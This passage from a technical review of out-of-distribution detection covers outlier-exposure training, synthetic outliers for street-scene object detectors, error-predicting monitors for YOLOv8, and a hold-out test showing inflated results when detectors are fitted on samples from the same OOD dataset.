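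WOODS is designed to learn without labelled outliers, from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images like those a camera collects in use. It tries to reject as much of the mixture as possible while keeping false alarms on known leaves and the classification loss below set limits. Shah found it hard to train, and a failed run can damage the classifier in a way that a post-hoc score can't. In the first attempts, a penalty grew until it dominated the loss, and validation accuracy fell by 20%. The other outlier losses also failed at high learning rates, where Outlier Exposure gave ordinary leaves nearly equal probabilities for every class.

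### Road scenes with the score held fixed

When a trained network with a new score beats an ordinary network with MSP, either the training or the score could be responsible. *SupLID* (Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) allows the two to be separated by testing the same scores on an ordinary segmentation network and on four versions that other researchers had retrained for anomaly detection. Its tables give each result with and without SupLID, the post-hoc correction the paper proposes. The figures below are FPR95 without the correction, averaged over five sets of road scenes.

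| Segmentation network | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| BE-OE | 30.8 | 23.1 |
| PEBAL | 27.9 | 19.1 |
| RPL | 21.6 | 5.7 |
| MetaOOD | 16.1 | 14.4 |

MetaOOD, which applies Outlier Exposure to segmentation, cuts MSP's error from 40.0% to 16.1% without changing the MSP formula. The other three networks also improve MSP, but by less. RPL was designed around the energy score, which does almost four times as well as MSP on that network, so the training and the score should match.

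SupLID improves the score without retraining the network. It divides the image into small patches and multiplies each patch's average score by an estimate of how many dimensions its nearest reference features spread over. On the ordinary network, adding SupLID to the energy score lowers FPR95 from 40.3% to 33.3%. This is a useful gain, but plain MSP has an FPR95 below 33.3% on all four retrained networks.

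The averages combine very different results from the test sets. On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web photographs, MetaOOD's training reduced MSP's FPR95 from 71.2% to 12.3%. On the Lost and Found images in the Fishyscapes benchmark, which show real obstacles on the road, FPR95 fell only from 40.3% to 38.2%. The five sets contain just 230 images, so small differences between the retrained networks mean little. Udayangani and colleagues don't say which class counts as positive, though segmentation papers usually report the reversed FPR95.

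### A class for unknown objects on the road

Object detectors have more to gain from outlier training, because a post-hoc score can't flag an object that has no box. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, train the detector to draw the missing boxes. Their method, SynOE-OD, has four steps:

1. ChatGPT lists 90 objects that would be unusual in a street, such as a penguin or a sofa.
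2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints these objects into driving scenes, either over a known object or on an empty stretch of road.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names, checks each painted object and draws a tight box around it.
4. The detector trains on the edited scenes with one extra class for all the unusual objects.

The next table compares SynOE-OD with VOS, which creates artificial outliers in feature space, and with an ordinary detector. All three started from the same real driving scenes. The ordinary detector can't mark an object as unknown, so the comparison counts every box it draws as a detection of an unknown object. AP is average precision, averaged over increasingly strict thresholds for box overlap.

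| Test set | Detector | Unknown objects found | False boxes | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | Ordinary | 25.5% | 144 | 11.3 |
| | VOS | 2.9% | 17 | 1.4 |
| | SynOE-OD | 85.2% | 471 | 47.6 |
| RoadAnomaly | Ordinary | 60.9% | 6,772 | 2.4 |
| | VOS | 39.8% | 2,359 | 2.2 |
| | SynOE-OD | 57.3% | 1,222 | 25.2 |
| Lost and Found | Ordinary | 28.7% | 3,932 | 5.4 |
| | VOS | 17.3% | 921 | 2.1 |
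| | SynOE-OD | 64.6% | 2,565 | 29.8 |

Ilyas and colleagues didn't test MSP or energy, but the ordinary detector's results limit what any such score could achieve. On RoadObstacle, the ordinary detector boxes only a quarter of the unknown objects, so even a perfect score applied to those boxes would miss the rest. SynOE-OD finds 85%. On RoadAnomaly, the ordinary detector boxes slightly more of the unknown objects than SynOE-OD does, but it also draws thousands of other boxes. A very good score could in principle compete with SynOE-OD there.

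VOS did worse than the ordinary detector on all three sets. Its artificial outliers affect how the detector classifies a box, but they don't train it to draw boxes around new kinds of objects.

A foundation model can also detect anomalies without this training. Grounding DINO, prompted to look for obstacles and similar things, reached an AP of 48.3 on RoadObstacle, about the same as SynOE-OD with a small ResNet-50 backbone (48.7). SynOE-OD did better on RoadAnomaly (26.0 against 19.5). Training Grounding DINO on the painted scenes raised its AP to 54.3 on RoadObstacle and 29.3 on RoadAnomaly.

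The quality of the boxes mattered more than the number of outliers. When Ilyas and colleagues skipped the step that tightens the boxes, AP on RoadObstacle fell from 46.9 to 1.3. Leaving 2,741 painted objects in the scenes without boxes also lowered AP on RoadAnomaly from 26.0 to 20.0, because the detector learned to treat such objects as background.

### Learning from the detector's mistakes

An error predictor needs a label z(x) for each training image, which is 1 if the network's output is wrong and 0 if it is right. Anyone with labelled images can produce these by running the network on them. The predictor then outputs a probability of error p(x), and the usual loss is

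−z(x) log p(x) − (1 − z(x)) log(1 − p(x))

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, use this loss for a detector that looks for people. An image counts as an error if the detector, YOLOv8, misses at least one person in it. Their monitor, KGFP, is a comparison monitor. One encoder turns YOLOv8's internal features into a vector u of 64 numbers, with some input from the foundation model DINO. A second encoder turns DINO's own description of the image into another vector v. The predicted probability of error depends on the angle between them:

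p(x) = (1 − cos(u, v)) / 2

KGFP keeps YOLOv8 and DINO fixed and trains only the parts that combine and encode their features. The two resulting vectors should point the same way when the detector is working well. Two random vectors with 64 entries are nearly perpendicular, so an input that either network handles poorly should produce a large angle. KGFP flags any image for which the cosine between the vectors is below 0.843.

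The table compares KGFP with post-hoc scores on YOLOv8's features and with two ordinary error predictors trained on the same labels. Each monitor's threshold is set to flag 5% of the validation images in which the detector finds everyone. The recall columns give the share of people that YOLOv8 finds in the images the monitor accepts. COCO contains ordinary photographs, while COCO-O contains cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

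| Monitor | Recall, COCO | Recall, COCO-O | AUROC for errors, COCO | AUROC for errors, COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 29.1 | – | – |
| GRAM | 65.4 | 29.8 | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1 | 32.8 | 54.3 | 68.9 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 32.4 | 53.3 | 66.2 |
| Error predictor, DINO features | 69.1 | 30.0 | – | – |
| Error predictor, DINO and YOLOv8 features | 83.7 | 34.2 | – | – |
| KGFP | 84.5 | 34.2 | 92.9 | 80.3 |

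On ordinary photographs, the post-hoc scores are hardly better than guessing. They measure novelty, and a photograph in which YOLOv8 misses someone need not be unusual. The monitors also had the advantage of learning from errors, while the scores were fitted only on images without errors, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test a score based on the detector's confidence, such as the number of boxes just below its threshold, which would be the natural simple baseline for missed objects.

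Most of KGFP's gain comes from combining the error labels with features from both networks. Replacing the angle with an ordinary classifier lowers recall by only 0.8 points on COCO and makes no difference on COCO-O. DINO's features alone are much less useful. None of the ablations trains a predictor on YOLOv8's features alone, so it is unclear how much DINO adds.

The trained monitor's advantage shrinks a lot on unfamiliar images. The paper's conclusion reports 85% recall on both familiar and new domains, but its results show 34.2% on COCO-O, five points better than no monitor. On sketches, ViM outperforms KGFP (34.1% against 29.5%). KGFP's AUROC on COCO-O is still 80%, so its ranking of images transfers better than the threshold chosen on ordinary photographs.

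The recall figures also don't measure how many images a monitor rejects. A monitor that accepted only pictures of one large, clearly visible person would have excellent recall but would reject too many images to be useful.

Both approaches are harder to use on a robot that moves according to what its camera sees. If the robot drops a cup, the mistake may have happened several seconds earlier, and no single frame obviously shows it. An error predictor therefore has to learn from whole failed attempts, whose first frames may look just like those of a successful attempt. A novelty score needs only successful attempts, but it has to judge every frame. If it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary frames and the frames are independent, it will interrupt more than 99% of 100-frame attempts. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would be lower, but a threshold chosen on single images is clearly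 unsuitable.

### Memorised anomalies

A monitor trained on known anomalies may learn to recognise only those. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, tested this on tabular data, where each case is a row of numbers. They trained detectors on some classes of anomaly, then gradually replaced the test anomalies with ones from classes absent from the training data.

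The failure was clearest when the known anomalies were far from the normal data and the new ones were close to it. Methods designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies, such as DevNet, did best on the known classes but fell behind general-purpose classifiers as the share of new classes grew. On Metal_nut, a data set of features extracted from photographs of industrial parts, DevNet gave high scores to the known anomalies and scores near zero to new ones, even nearby ones.

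The general-purpose classifiers were trained on the same labelled anomalies, but their performance fell less. GANomaly, which models normal data, performed steadily as the anomalies changed, but it was usually no better than detectors that use no labels. Yao and colleagues gave the detectors rows of numbers, some of them derived from photographs, so the test doesn't show how often monitors trained directly on images fail in the same way.

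Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, found a related problem in image classification. Researchers sometimes use sample OOD images to fit a combination of scores or a direction in feature space. They usually fit it on some images from an OOD data set and test it on others from the same set. This test can show that a detector has memorised particular images, but not that it has learned to recognise the data set. For example, a detector that only recognises texture photographs would easily pass a test on a texture data set.

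Their hold-out test works as follows:

1. Split every OOD data set in half.
2. Fit the detector on the first half of one set, say Textures, and measure its AUROC on the second half.
3. Fit it again on the first halves of all the *other* OOD sets, and measure its AUROC on the same second half of Textures.
4. Subtract the second AUROC from the first, and average the difference over all the sets.

Lee and Kang call the result "the inflation." The table gives averages over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. The detector in the first row isn't fitted on any OOD images. It compares the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes.

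| What the detector fits on OOD images | ImageNet, same set → other sets | Inflation | CIFAR-100, same set → other sets | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 → 89.1 | 0 | 80.8 → 80.8 | 0 |
| One constant | 89.9 → 89.4 | 0.5 | 82.3 → 80.8 | 1.5 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.1 → 90.2 | 1.9 | 85.2 → 80.4 | 4.8 |
| A direction in feature space | 98.9 → 91.7 | 7.3 | 94.5 → 74.7 | 19.8 |
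| A small neural network on the features | 99.1 → 91.4 | 7.7 | 94.2 → 74.5 | 19.7 |

On ImageNet, fitting a direction appears to raise AUROC by almost ten points, but the gain is only 2.5 points on a data set that wasn't used for fitting. On CIFAR-100, it appears to raise AUROC by 14 points but lowers it by six on a data set that wasn't used for fitting.

The inflation depends more on whether the detector's input shows which classes an image is close to, and the number of fitted parameters doesn't explain it. Lee and Kang gave one detector an image's distances to all the classes in a fixed order and another the same distances sorted by size. The sorted list still shows how far the image is from its nearest class, but not which class that is. On ImageNet the inflation was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with the sorted list. An OOD set whose images lie near particular classes is easier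 to recognise from the fixed-order list.

They also give a formula. Let Δ be the shift from the average ID features to the average features of the tested OOD set, and θ the angle between Δ and the average shift of the other OOD sets. Distances and angles here allow for how much the features normally vary. For a linear detector, the loss in separation is

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

If Δ has length 3 and the angle is 60 degrees, the separation drops from 3 to 1.5. With bell-shaped scores, this lowers AUROC from 98% to 86%. If the angle is 25 degrees, AUROC stays above 97%. The formula requires only the images used for fitting, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the inflation measured on ImageNet.

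Choosing one constant on OpenOOD's validation set did not measurably inflate results on either benchmark. Ordinary tuning of a method with a single setting therefore looks safe, which is consistent with the small losses Mondal and colleagues found when they tuned such methods without OOD images.

Lee and Kang fitted detectors only on the features of finished classifiers, so their figures don't apply directly to networks retrained on outliers. Shah and Ilyas and colleagues also tested on data sets that hadn't supplied the training outliers, so their gains there can't come from recognising the same data set. In the apple-leaf test, cars, flowers and the training outliers probably all differ from leaves in much the same direction. If so, θ in the formula is small, and a detector trained on one kind of outlier works on the others.

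### What decides the contest

Training outliers have to resemble real anomalies in whatever features the network learns to use. To test how close the resemblance must be, Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 of their 90 painted classes that also occur in the test sets and retrained the detector. With the ResNet-50 backbone, AP fell by 1.5 points on RoadObstacle, 0.2 on RoadAnomaly and 1.5 on Lost and Found. Removing 20 classes that don't occur in the test sets lowered it by 0.1 to 0.5 points. The detector therefore doesn't depend much on having seen the same classes.

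That test mostly holds out individual classes rather than whole categories. It removed 11 animals and nine kinds of road debris, but dozens of other animals stayed in the training scenes. Seeing a painted goat in training gives a detector some help in finding a sheep. A stricter test would remove every animal, retrain the detector and count how many animals it still finds. The current results show that the method copes with new members of familiar groups, but not how well it would detect an object unlike anything on ChatGPT's list.

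Training an error predictor requires labelled mistakes, and good networks, like Guérin and colleagues' ResNet-34, make few mistakes on their own training images. Zimmermann and colleagues could use the detector's training images because it still missed many people in them, but for most classifiers the labels would have to come from new images. The labels also go out of date when someone retrains the network, because the new version makes different mistakes.

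The last condition is how much the training lowers accuracy on known classes. Energy fine-tuning lowered the leaf classifier's accuracy by 1.1 points. In a stream of 10,000 images of which 100 are OOD, that is about 109 extra mistakes on the known leaves, more than the number of OOD images. Outlier Exposure and the extra class caused no such loss in Shah's tests.

SynOE-OD lowered average precision (AP) on known objects from 40.8 to 38.8. Bicycles lost the most, 3.5 points, partly because the image generator had painted over more than a third of the labelled ones. Buses, which it never painted over, lost 0.7. Training with only a quarter of the outliers kept most of the benefit, with an AP of 46.4 on RoadObstacle compared with 48.7 for the full set, and lowered AP on known objects by only 0.4 points. With longer training, AP on known objects rose from about 34 after the first pass through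 the data to 41 after the fourth, while AP on Lost and Found fell from 36.1 to 27.5.

A user who can't accept any loss of accuracy on the known classes can keep classifying with the original network and run the retrained one only as a monitor. This roughly doubles the computation for each image.
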